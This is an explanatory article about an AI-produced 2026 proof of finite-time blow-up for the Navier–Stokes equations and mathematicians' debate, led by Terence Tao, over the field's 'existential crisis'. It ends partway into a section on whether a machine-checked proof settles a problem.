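# Terence Tao's "existential crisis" and the role of human mathematicians after the Navier-Stokes proof

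## The Navier-Stokes result and how it was obtained

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for the motion of fluids such as water and air. According to the theorem, a fluid that obeys these equations can start at rest, be driven only by a smooth external force, and still reach unbounded speed in a finite time. Whether this could happen had been an open question for roughly 90 years. The news agency AFP then reported that an existential crisis in the field had shaken Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the best-known living mathematicians, and a wide debate began over what human mathematicians will do if AI finds proofs by itself.

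An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question that nobody has yet answered with a proof, a chain of logical steps that leaves no room for exceptions. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven open problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles list them in *The Millennium Prize Problems*: the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture, the Navier–Stokes equation, the Poincaré conjecture, P versus NP, the Riemann hypothesis and quantum Yang–Mills theory. Before September 2026 only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved.

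### The equations and blow-up

The unknowns are the velocity u of the fluid and its pressure p, at every point of space and every moment. The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

div u = 0

Fefferman (2022) explains in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* that the first line is Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration, which has two parts. The term ∂u/∂t is the change in velocity at a fixed point, and (u · ∇)u is the change that occurs as the flow carries the parcel to a point where the velocity is different. On the right, −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure. The term ν∆u is friction inside the fluid, which evens out differences in velocity, and ν is the viscosity, which is larger for honey than for water. The last term, f, is any outside force, such as gravity.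 The second line means that the fluid is incompressible, so as much flows into any small region as flows out. When ν is zero, these become the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

Blow-up, or a singularity, occurs when a solution starts smooth and some quantity in it becomes infinite after a finite time. ("Smooth" means that one can differentiate it any number of times.) A much simpler equation shows how this can happen:

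dy/dt = y², with y(0) = 1.

For dy/dt = y² with y(0) = 1, dividing by y² and integrating gives −1/y = t − 1, so y = 1/(1 − t). The solution is 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. It becomes infinite at t = 1 and cannot be continued past that time. The solution of dy/dt = y, which is eᵗ, also grows fast but is finite at every time. Squaring y causes the blow-up because it makes the growth rate increase faster than y itself.

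The Navier–Stokes equations contain a term of the same kind, (u · ∇)u, which multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change in space. They also contain friction, which works against it. Adding friction to the toy equation gives, for example, dy/dt = y² − 2y. A solution that starts at 1 then decays to zero, while one that starts at 3 still blows up, at t = ½ ln 3, or about 0.55. Something similar holds for fluids. Fefferman notes that a three-dimensional flow stays smooth forever if its initial velocity is small enough, and at least for a while if it is larger. In two dimensions, the flow stays smooth forever even if its initial velocity is large.

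The toy model leaves out an important fact about fluids, which is that the term (u · ∇)u moves energy from place to place but cannot create any. The speed can therefore become infinite only if the energy crowds into an ever smaller region. Viscosity resists this crowding, and before 2026 nobody knew whether it was always strong enough to keep the speed finite.

### The official problem, and the part OpenAI proved

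Fefferman wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Institute. It asks for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Form | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What has to be proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow gives a solution that stays smooth forever, with bounded energy |
| B | Space with a repeating pattern, like a box whose opposite faces are joined | None | Every smooth starting flow gives a solution that stays smooth forever |
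| C | All of three-dimensional space | A smooth force is allowed | For some starting flow and some force, no solution stays smooth forever with bounded energy |
| D | Space with a repeating pattern | A smooth force is allowed | For some starting flow and some force, no solution stays smooth forever |

Further conditions rule out trivial answers. In forms A and C, for instance, the starting flow must fade quickly at great distances, and in C and D the force must die out over time.

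Forms A and B concern fluids with no external force, while C and D allow a force that the solver chooses. A proof of C could therefore leave A undecided, because a fluid that breaks down under a carefully chosen force might never do so without one. Fefferman offered the four options to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

OpenAI proved forms C and D. Its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), states that the fluid "has a smooth force applied to it". OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a paper of more than 160 pages, gives the exact theorem. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, zero outside a bounded region and a bounded stretch of time, that makes the greatest speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without limit as time 1 approaches. The motion stays smooth until then, and the kinetic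 energy stays bounded throughout. Because the whole motion takes place inside a bounded region, the construction also fits into a repeating box, which gives form D.

The freedom to choose the force helps a great deal, as the paper explains. Any incompressible flow solves the equation if the force f is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is put into it. In the toy setting, one could pick y = 1/(1 − t) and define the push as whatever produces that solution. But the push would generally be infinite at t = 1 as well, and it is already clear that an infinite push can produce an infinite speed. The task is to find a flow in which the separate terms (acceleration, pressure, friction) all become infinite but cancel precisely enough that the leftover force and all its derivatives stay finite.

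OpenAI's flow is a vortex, a spinning column of fluid that spirals inward and shoots out along its axis as it shrinks. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height a little more slowly, like τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. Speeds around and along the axis grow like τ^(−1/2−h). Energy scales as speed squared times volume, so the energy in the core scales as τ^(−1−2h) × τ^(3/2−h) = τ^(1/2−3h), which tends to zero even as the speed becomes infinite.

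With the vortex alone, the terms of the equations don't balance in the ring where it meets the calmer fluid outside, and the outside force needed to balance them there would become infinite. The proof therefore adds small rippling pulses in the ring. An exponentially small force starts each pulse, and the vortex's shear (neighboring layers sliding past one another) makes it grow. The momentum the pulses carry then supplies the missing push. Further corrections remove the rest of the imbalance, and the force that remains is smooth right through the singular time.

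### The route through an outside force

Very few people had been looking for a blow-up of this type. In Quanta's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid recalls that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity, though many thought the Euler equations did. Opinion began to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found an Euler flow inside a cylinder that appeared to blow up. After that, the dominant approach to both sets of equations was to run a computer simulation and then rigorously control its errors.

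Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University, went another way. Starting with Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation, they built singular flows by hand, with no computer, and let an outside force do part of the work. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, sets out their strategy in an abstract form that needs little background. Write the equation of motion as N(u) = f. Suppose that one already has a well-behaved flow u_lo with a smooth force f_lo. Add to it a fine ripple u_hi, which emerges only shortly before the intended blow-up time. The new flow needs a slightly different force:

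N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi.

If the ripple nearly obeys the equation on top of the old flow, then f_hi is tiny even when u_hi is fairly large. The sum then becomes the old flow for the next step, which adds a still finer ripple even closer to the blow-up time, and the process repeats indefinitely. In the limit the flow becomes singular, but with luck the total force does not. In a shorter post the same night, Tao (2026) added that the coarse part of the flow drives the process by amplifying each new ripple exponentially, while the ripple hardly affects the coarse part.

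The hard part is keeping the force smooth. Each differentiation multiplies the size of a ripple by its frequency, and the frequencies here grow without bound. The prize problem requires the total force to have every derivative, so the corrections f_hi must shrink faster than any power of the frequency grows. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a blow-up for the Euler equations, but with a rougher force. OpenAI, in a separate paper on the Euler equations, describes that force as having one derivative and a little less than half of another.

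The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, took up this program about a year before the announcement and used AI models to extend it. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blow-up of the Euler equations with a smooth force. A week later they had a computer-checked version. They also had the result for two simpler fluid models, the Boussinesq equation and the equation for flow through a porous medium.

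For the porous-medium case, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) report in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* that they used Anthropic's model Claude to identify the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduce it. They came up with the ideas for adapting the construction themselves, while Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex wrote most of the text and kept track of the many constants. The machine-written proofs were hard to read. Tao quotes the pair calling one draft "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". They were still rewriting it when they went public, earlier than planned, just before midnight on 7 September. OpenAI's announcement followed about 12 hours later.

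### How OpenAI's agents found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August and described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the model it was then selling. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They decided to try the unreleased model on all the problems that were still open and a few other well-known questions.

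OpenAI ran the model as AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by itself, using tools and sometimes exchanging messages with other agents. These agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI sorted them into groups, let the agents within each group exchange messages, and gave different groups different variants of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received forms A and B, and others received C and D.

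Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, proving after about 50 hours of work that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other prize problems and showed them the Euler solution. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and passed these on to the other groups. The group that succeeded had received ideas collected this way and had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. It reached its proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

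GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step without understanding them. As Quanta points out, people must still make sure that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant to prove. Here that means comparing the formal statement with Fefferman's form C, a far smaller task than reading 160 pages of estimates. Checking a proof this way does not settle whether it also gives mathematicians understanding.

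The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models generate. Across all the problems, agents sent 4.9 million messages and produced 300 billion tokens. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million, which fits the executives' description, but the unreleased model's actual running cost is not public.

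OpenAI calls the proof autonomous, meaning that AI found it after a human supplied the problem but no part of the argument. That label seems fair, with some qualifications. The digests that staff passed between groups drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and the hint to try C and D contained no more than the official problem statement does. But people chose the problem, judged from the Euler success that it was within reach, and decided where to direct thousands of agents. The agents could also read the published literature. According to Quanta, both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story. The historical section of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not mention them, although its Euler paper does. Both constructions use finer and finer ripples that the larger flow amplifies. In OpenAI's proof, however,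 a collapsing vortex produces the infinite speed and the ripples repair the force, whereas in the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa scheme the cascade of ripples is itself the singularity.

### The dispute over credit

According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged in the statement accompanying his results that OpenAI had turned to the outside-force route only after word of his work with Alpöge reached the company. The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex, which they believed was private. Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI told him its model had not had access to that material, but did not answer when he asked whether its training had involved user data. He also alleged that OpenAI had offered him sole authorship of a paper on its Navier–Stokes result and wanted to exclude Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. He said he did not know how OpenAI's team had arrived at its proof so quickly.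 Scientific American reported OpenAI's denial the next day. In its announcement, OpenAI agreed that a rumor, which it later connected with the pair, had prompted its effort, and it acknowledged that their result on the Euler equations with a force came first. But it wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before it was public, that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also said that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. There is no public evidence that OpenAI read their drafts, but by the company's own account, its models may have benefited indirectly through training. Axios said this raised a question of trust for any researcher who uses a commercial model to work on unpublished discoveries.

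### The version without a force

Some mathematicians soon objected that the proof relies on a force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported on 21 September that most experts had always had the problem without a force in mind, and that some regarded form C as a loophole. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepted that the Clay problem was settled but held that the most important problem was not. Córdoba disagreed about the force, since every known fluid is under some outside influence, such as gravity. But the force in OpenAI's proof is unlike gravity because every detail of it is contrived. A few days before Howlett's report, three mathematicians had posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force.

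The unforced case needed a different idea, which came within ten weeks. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the approach as one of those that experts had expected to work. The first step is to construct numerically a flow that comes close to repeating its own pattern at ever smaller scales. Rigorous estimates then show that an exact solution lies near the approximate one. This is closer to Hou's computer-assisted tradition than to the cascades that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa constructed by hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the work runs to 79 pages and roughly 600,000 lines of Lean. The Lean proof takes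 the numerical flow as an input, and on the day of posting Alpöge and Buckmaster had published only a digital fingerprint of that file, with the file itself to follow.

The result covers both open space and the repeating box. It therefore shows that forms A and B, which OpenAI's theorem had left undecided, are false. It also proves C and D a second time, since a force of zero is a smooth force.

On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper with Matei Coiculescu on the Euler equations, *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026). Tao calls the proof human-readable, and the three have also formalized it in Lean. OpenAI's agents had already settled the unforced Euler question in September, so the new proof is of interest partly because people can follow it. The three construct a smooth starting flow in a repeating box in which the speed stays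 bounded while the vorticity, the local rate of spinning, becomes infinite at a single point. (In a Navier–Stokes blow-up, where the fluid has viscosity, the speed always becomes infinite.) As in the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa cascade, they add one wave after another, each at a higher frequency, and each wave's shear amplifies the next. To do without the force, they adjust the starting velocity at every step so that the errors disappear in the limit. Buckmaster thanks Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for discussions of their work, "which laid the foundation for this construction", and all three thank Anthropic for supporting the collaboration.

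### The prize

The result cannot quickly earn the million-dollar Millennium Prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or in an outlet that the institute approves under relaxed conditions on expert advice. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must have won general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute then decides whether to convene a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine it. Even a paper published on the day of OpenAI's announcement could not earn a prize before September 2028. For Navier–Stokes, a proof of either blow-up or smoothness qualifies.

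OpenAI has stated that it does not intend to claim the prize. Nobody can apply for it, because the institute accepts no direct submissions and monitors the literature instead. Under its rules, the institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier, and it may name that work in the citation or recommend that its author share the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could therefore receive part of the prize for their earlier work.

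## What Tao and others meant by an existential crisis

Tao himself used the phrase "existential crisis". *Crisis existencial* (2026), the Spanish text of an AFP report that the Paraguayan newspaper La Nación printed on 17 September, quotes him directly as feeling "completamente trastornado por una crisis existencial en mi campo" (completely shaken by an existential crisis in my field). Tao presumably spoke English, though, and *trastornado* could translate anything from "upset" to "unhinged", so his original wording may have been milder or stronger than "shaken".

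Others had been using the word "existential" for months, so the sense of crisis is older than the Navier–Stokes proof, which mainly spread it. In March, Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, wrote that AI tools "pose existential risks to the livelihoods" of the skilled people they appear to replace. Early in August, a group of top mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to discuss what would be left for them to do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026), a reprint from the Washington Post, describes that as an existential question. On 31 August, after interviewing more than a dozen leading mathematicians, the online magazine Coda Story wrote, "The crisis is existential". On 19 September, the mathematician Po-Shen Loh wrote on Tao's blog that the moment of existential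 crisis had reached mathematics, as it had already reached other human pursuits. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, goes on to argue that there will be too few people for all the work.

### The AFP interviews

AFP also quotes five other researchers, none of whom doubts that the machines' new ability is real. Antonio Auffinger of Northwestern University recalls that only a year earlier even the most advanced models constantly hallucinated (made things up) in their reasoning, whereas now they can build long chains of argument without straying. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University goes further, saying that if "they" (apparently the AI companies) decide to study the questions that interest mathematicians for their own research, they could solve them easily. Strogatz had already sounded resigned in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM), the field's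 main gathering, held every four years. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), he speaks of a "good run" of three or four thousand years for human mathematicians, who now face a "new kid in town".

The interviewees differ on how much of the achievement belongs to the AI. Benjamin Antieau, also of Northwestern, says he is shocked and stunned, but adds that OpenAI's system built on an approach that mathematicians had been developing for years. The agents did rely heavily on the published work of those mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

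Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University makes the broader claim that AI widens the range of what people can prove but not the range of ideas they can explore. He sees no creative leap that brings something new to mathematics. His claim is harder to check than Antieau's because people would have to agree on what counts as a new idea. Other researchers who have worked closely with the models disagree with him. The computer scientist Amit Sahai wrote on Tao's blog the following week that the systems he has worked with "are already producing beautiful new ideas" (Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*).

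Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) sees a human contribution in the design of the AI tools. According to AFP, her team used AI to solve a simplified form of the problem, for the Euler equations, without relying on earlier work. Her tool was a physics-informed neural network, which takes a position and a time and returns a velocity and a pressure. Training adjusts the network until its output violates the equations of motion as little as possible. Unlike a language model, it doesn't learn from papers. She remarks that one could say OpenAI relied on humans more than her team did, but that designing the network and getting it to work took a lot of human creativity. She also expects humans to keep a range of possibilities that AI cannot reach. She gives no argument for this in AFP's report, and it doesn't follow from people having designed this year's tools.

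The report also contains a disagreement about who will pose the questions. Auffinger says mathematicians will keep an important role even if AI can answer everything, because their work is to formulate questions that will help society, rather than to get from point A to point B. This assumes that asking questions can be separated from answering them, and Tao's comments suggest that it can't. In a Mastodon post quoted by AFP, Tao wrote that for an AI model only the goal matters, and that the model solves the problem without producing the lessons, new perspectives, collaborations and new goals. If mathematicians find most of their new questions while struggling with old ones, then leaving the answers to AI will eventually give them less to ask. Auffinger could still be right if enough good questions came from outside mathematics, from the needs of science and society, but nobody in the report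 estimates how many do.

Opinions on the future of the profession vary widely. At one end, AFP cites Elon Musk, who runs an AI company and is not a mathematician. He predicted in January that AI would crush mathematics within a year and that the subject would become extremely banal for it. Auffinger and Anandkumar both expect people to keep a substantial role. Tao does not predict an outcome, but argues that companies and mathematicians should pursue AI that serves mathematicians rather than AI meant to replace them. AFP also reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, had warned the previous Friday of a possible "destructive effect" on research.

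### Four worries

People who speak of the crisis mean at least four different things by it: the loss of purpose, of careers, of good problems, and of control to companies. A person can experience one without the others. For example, a professor with a permanent post may stop feeling that the work is worth doing, while a student may find it as absorbing as ever but lose the prospect of a post. Tao has expressed all four concerns, some more strongly than others.

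Loss of purpose is closest to the ordinary meaning of "existential crisis." In a post that went viral in August, Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student in pure mathematics, confessed to a "spiritual crisis" because he thought AI would take away the most meaningful part of his work and mathematicians were turning into spectators (Taipei Times, 2026). Sahai describes a related feeling. He remembers fellow undergraduates who understood new mathematics, but so much more slowly than the best students that they gave up their dream of research. He writes that all mathematicians are about to learn what it is like to be unable to keep up. Most people who love the subject have always been in this position relative to somebody, but that offers limited comfort to Hampshire, who minds losing the discovery itself more than being slower than others.

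Tao expresses this worry about the discipline more than about himself. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) presents his talk at the July congress as a call for mathematicians to start asking philosophical questions about their field's goals and values. The worry makes sense only if mathematicians want more from their work than to know which statements are true, because otherwise faster proofs would be pure gain. Tao tries to say what else they want by listing what goes missing (lessons, perspectives, collaborations, new goals).

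Careers are the most urgent concern for young people. On 8 October the number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo published a message on Tao's blog from an undergraduate who had wanted to become an academic mathematician and was now "completely at an utter loss". In *What should we tell our students?*, Lozano-Robledo (2026) advises students to stay calm and keep studying, but adds that he has received other messages like this one and that students are making their decisions now.

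Some senior mathematicians share the student's fear. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said he expects AI to be "robustly superhuman" very soon at the work that professional mathematicians currently do. The mathematician Daniel Litt described to the Washington Post a worst case in which society has little incentive to keep human experts. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI will not make the profession obsolete but will shift its focus from priority and publication records to understanding, judgment and communication. Their prediction and Tsimerman's could both be true, since his is about what mathematicians *currently* do. But even if society needs mathematicians in the long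 run, universities may not be hiring when a current undergraduate finishes her doctorate.

Tao told the New York Times that AI threatens senior academics like himself less than people starting out. He has had a permanent post since he was 24.

Tao has developed the loss of good problems more than the other three worries. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, he wrote on Mastodon that an AI-generated solution of the Navier–Stokes problem was becoming realistic, and that it might arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He reasons that the answer has little direct practical use, because engineers and weather forecasters already know well what their simulations can and cannot do, and that the problem's value lay in the mathematics people would have to invent to solve it. After the announcement, he made the same point to Metz in *OpenAI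 says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, calling these questions "lighthouses".

A mathematical answer can come with little insight into how it was found, as happened in August with new Hadamard matrices. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The smallest interesting one has the rows (+1, +1) and (+1, −1). For many larger sizes, nobody knew whether such an array existed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted several new ones on X as long strings of plus and minus signs. Anyone can check such an array by comparing its rows, but the signs don't show how to find the next one, and Anthropic declined to release the logs or the derivation. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney said he felt as if someone had sprayed weedkiller over the whole garden of mathematics. His reaction comes from a summary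 of the New Yorker's profile of Tao on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *千禧年数学难题被AI一周攻克，陶哲轩却说整个学科正面临危机* (2026) (roughly, "AI cracks a Millennium Problem in a week, but Terence Tao says the whole discipline faces a crisis").

Withheld logs also illustrate the loss of control to companies. A handful of firms own the strongest models and decide which problems to attack, how much to spend and what to publish, which is why Strogatz's "if they decide" matters. The physicist Rikab Gambhir satirized this arrangement after OpenAI released hundreds of results at once on 6 October. In *Why are we even doing all this?*, Gambhir (2026) pretends that every academic's childhood dream is for a corporation to compile a list of obscure facts nobody can understand, as a marketing gimmick before it sells shares to the public. Tao published the piece on his blog, and he told the newsletter Ultracold that technology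 companies were trying to co-opt and reshape the story of what is happening to mathematics.

Companies could do something about this last worry by changing their behavior. If Anthropic had published its logs in August, Williamson would have had some of the reasoning he missed, but Hampshire would still have been a spectator.

### The comparison with the foundational crisis

In his congress talk, Tao compared the present with the foundational crisis of the early twentieth century. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes that crisis as a time when paradoxes and incompleteness theorems forced mathematicians to reexamine the field's basic assumptions. According to New Scientist excerpts in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, Tao warned that mathematicians face their gravest danger in more than a century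 and should come together to reimagine what it means to be a mathematician.

The earlier crisis concerned whether mathematics was consistent, that is, free of contradictions. By 1900 many mathematicians hoped to build the whole subject on sets, and they assumed that any clearly stated property defines a set. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that this cannot be right. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves:

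R = {x : x ∉ x}

If R is a member of itself, then by its definition it is not. If R is not a member of itself, then it meets the condition for membership, so it is. Either way there is a contradiction, and a theory with even one contradiction proves every statement, which makes its proofs worthless. To see why, suppose that P and not-P both hold, and let Q be any statement, such as 1 = 2. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true. Since not-P also holds, Q must be true.

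Mathematicians avoided Russell's paradox by restricting how one may form sets. In the axioms that Ernst Zermelo published in 1908, a property can only pick out members of a set A that one already has. Russell's construction then gives {x ∈ A : x ∉ x}, and his argument shows only that this set is not a member of A, which is not a contradiction. David Hilbert also wanted a proof that axioms of this sort could never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if its axioms can be listed mechanically and it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Most mathematicians accepted the new axioms without the proof Hilbert wanted and returned to their work.

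Nothing that happened in 2026 suggests a contradiction in mathematics. If anything, the AI results have made correctness easier to establish, since machines have checked several of the largest proofs behind the current crisis line by line in Lean. Lean's logic descends from type theory, which Russell devised during the first crisis to block his own paradox.

The current crisis is about what mathematicians are trying to achieve and how they should go about it. Ultracold's interviewer describes Tao's view as that of "a deep crisis of practices and values". Such a crisis is less likely to end the way the older one did. Zermelo could answer Russell with a better list of axioms, and other mathematicians could check that it blocked the paradox, but no theorem will establish what mathematics is for. The current crisis also affects more mathematicians. A number theorist in 1910 could safely ignore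 the paradoxes of set theory, whereas in October 2026 some mathematicians who were close to solving problems they had worked on for years found overnight that OpenAI had solved them first.

The philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad, writing on Tao's blog on 5 October, chose a different precedent. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) opens with Howard Stein's remark that mathematics underwent a transformation in the nineteenth century so profound that it was "a second birth of the subject". Mathematicians such as Riemann and Dedekind turned from calculating with formulas towards reasoning about abstract concepts. Their aims and habits changed, but the results they had inherited mostly stood. The nineteenth century looks like the better match in that respect. Avigad also finds the tone of the community's blog responses "generally positive and encouraging", which surprised the technology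 entrepreneurs he told. He may be right about the blogs, but established researchers write most of those posts, and the undergraduate who wrote to Lozano-Robledo might describe the tone differently.

### How Tao's view changed

Tao has been testing language models on mathematics for years, and his public remarks have changed with their abilities. In September 2024 he tried one of OpenAI's models on difficult problems and said it felt like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. OpenAI's promotional article *Terence Tao* (March 2026) includes the remark and describes how he moved from cautious experiments to regular use over the next year or so. He used ChatGPT to make images and write code for his research, including a paper on the prime factors of consecutive integers.

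Tao dates the change to 2025, which he calls "the year when AI really started being useful for many different tasks". Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), which quotes him, also explains what had persuaded mathematicians in general. Models did unexpectedly well on problems from the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Skeptics then tried the models and found that they could also help with new research, sometimes doing in a day what had taken weeks or months. At this stage Tao was assessing AI as a tool. His March 2026 paper with Klowden raises the threat to livelihoods, but for skilled workers of every kind.

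In July the threat became specific to mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old claim that any network which stays connected when one link fails has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the model was instructed to spend at least eight hours on the task and finished in one. On 20 July Alpöge announced that Anthropic's model Fable, working alone, had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when one can undo a transformation built from polynomials. Tao began digesting that result. At the congress in Philadelphia, which opened within days, he made his comparison with the foundational crisis and asked his colleagues to think about their goals. The Decoder still called his outlook cautiously optimistic.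 Its assessment that the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems were as far out of reach for AI as for humans held for only a few weeks.

In a Mastodon thread on 3 September, Tao wrote that Navier–Stokes had until recently been on track to become one of the best examples of AI and mathematicians advancing a field together. His tone changed at the prospect of a solution produced mainly by AI that would leave the field with little to build on. The next day, Lausson (2026) reported in *Pour le salut de la discipline* that Tao had proposed declaring some categories of problems off limits to AI, to avoid destroying the ecosystem in which future mathematicians learn their craft.

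Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao told an audience at Caltech that he had just had the strangest week of his life, according to Rivka Galchen's profile of him in the New Yorker. He joked that he would normally have used AI to make fancier slides. The profile was published on 1 November, and Fitzgerald (2026) recommended it to Longreads readers in *The Year Math Changed Forever*. In the Chinese summary of the profile, Tao also calls the current speed crazy and says that mathematicians must slow down. He says that mathematics has gone from a scarcity of proofs before 2025 to a flood of them, and that mathematicians are losing the slow thinking that gives rise to new problems.

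His most quoted line, "I'm on a war footing", dates from the same days. The New York Times printed it on 16 October, but Bumiller (2026) makes clear in *Why One of the World’s Greatest Mathematicians Is on a ‘War Footing’* that he said it over coffee at a workshop at his own university shortly after the Navier–Stokes announcement. It is therefore not evidence that his view hardened further in October. The words "existential crisis" in the article are Bumiller's own. She found him doing very little mathematics, because colleagues were looking to him for answers and he had accepted a role as the field's unofficial spokesman. "There are no rules any more", he told her, and he was "just numb to what would have been jaw-dropping events" a year earlier. OpenAI released its more than 350 findings, across nearly every branch of mathematics, on 6 October, after that conversation.

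He did not turn against AI. He published guest posts on his blog in September and October, several of them about the damage AI might do, with a note in his name saying that AI had converted them from another file format.

His tone was more hopeful again by November. Harvard FAS's *In a dark moment for mathematics*, published on 20 November, reports that he told a packed hall the future was "quite bright" and outlined a reformed discipline he called "Math 2.0". That day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their proof of blow-up without a force, and Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Ten days later, the mathematician Christina Pagel wrote *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, subtitled "An existential crisis of a post" (Pagel, 2026).

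## Whether a checked proof settles a mathematical problem

Tao assumes that a correct proof can leave something out when he complains that an AI model reaches the goal without the lessons along the way. A domino puzzle shows what might be missing. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighboring squares, cover the remaining 62 squares?

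Dominoes cannot exactly cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A computer can establish this by trying every arrangement, and a record of the search in a language such as Lean would be a formal proof. Another computer could check every step, but nobody would learn from it why the dominoes don't fit, or whether they would fit on a 10-by-10 board. A shorter proof uses the colors of the squares. Opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, but every domino covers one square of each color. The same reasoning works for any board with an even number of squares along each side. This is an intelligible proof, meaning one whose ideas mathematicians can grasp, explain to one another and reuse.

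Mathematicians can also write the coloring argument in Lean, so a proof can be both formal and intelligible. The dispute is about whether a problem is solved when mathematicians have an answer and a formal proof but no ideas that they can pass on.

### The argument of *After Math*

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that a checked proof does not settle a mathematical problem. The two philosophers published the essay on Tao's blog four days after OpenAI's announcement, to dispute the story that AI has "solved" mathematics as it is said to have solved chess and Go. They think the story depends on the false assumptions that AI really did solve a problem and that mathematics is only about solving problems. They dispute the first assumption in four steps.

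1. Solving a mathematical problem takes a proof that is both valid and intelligible.
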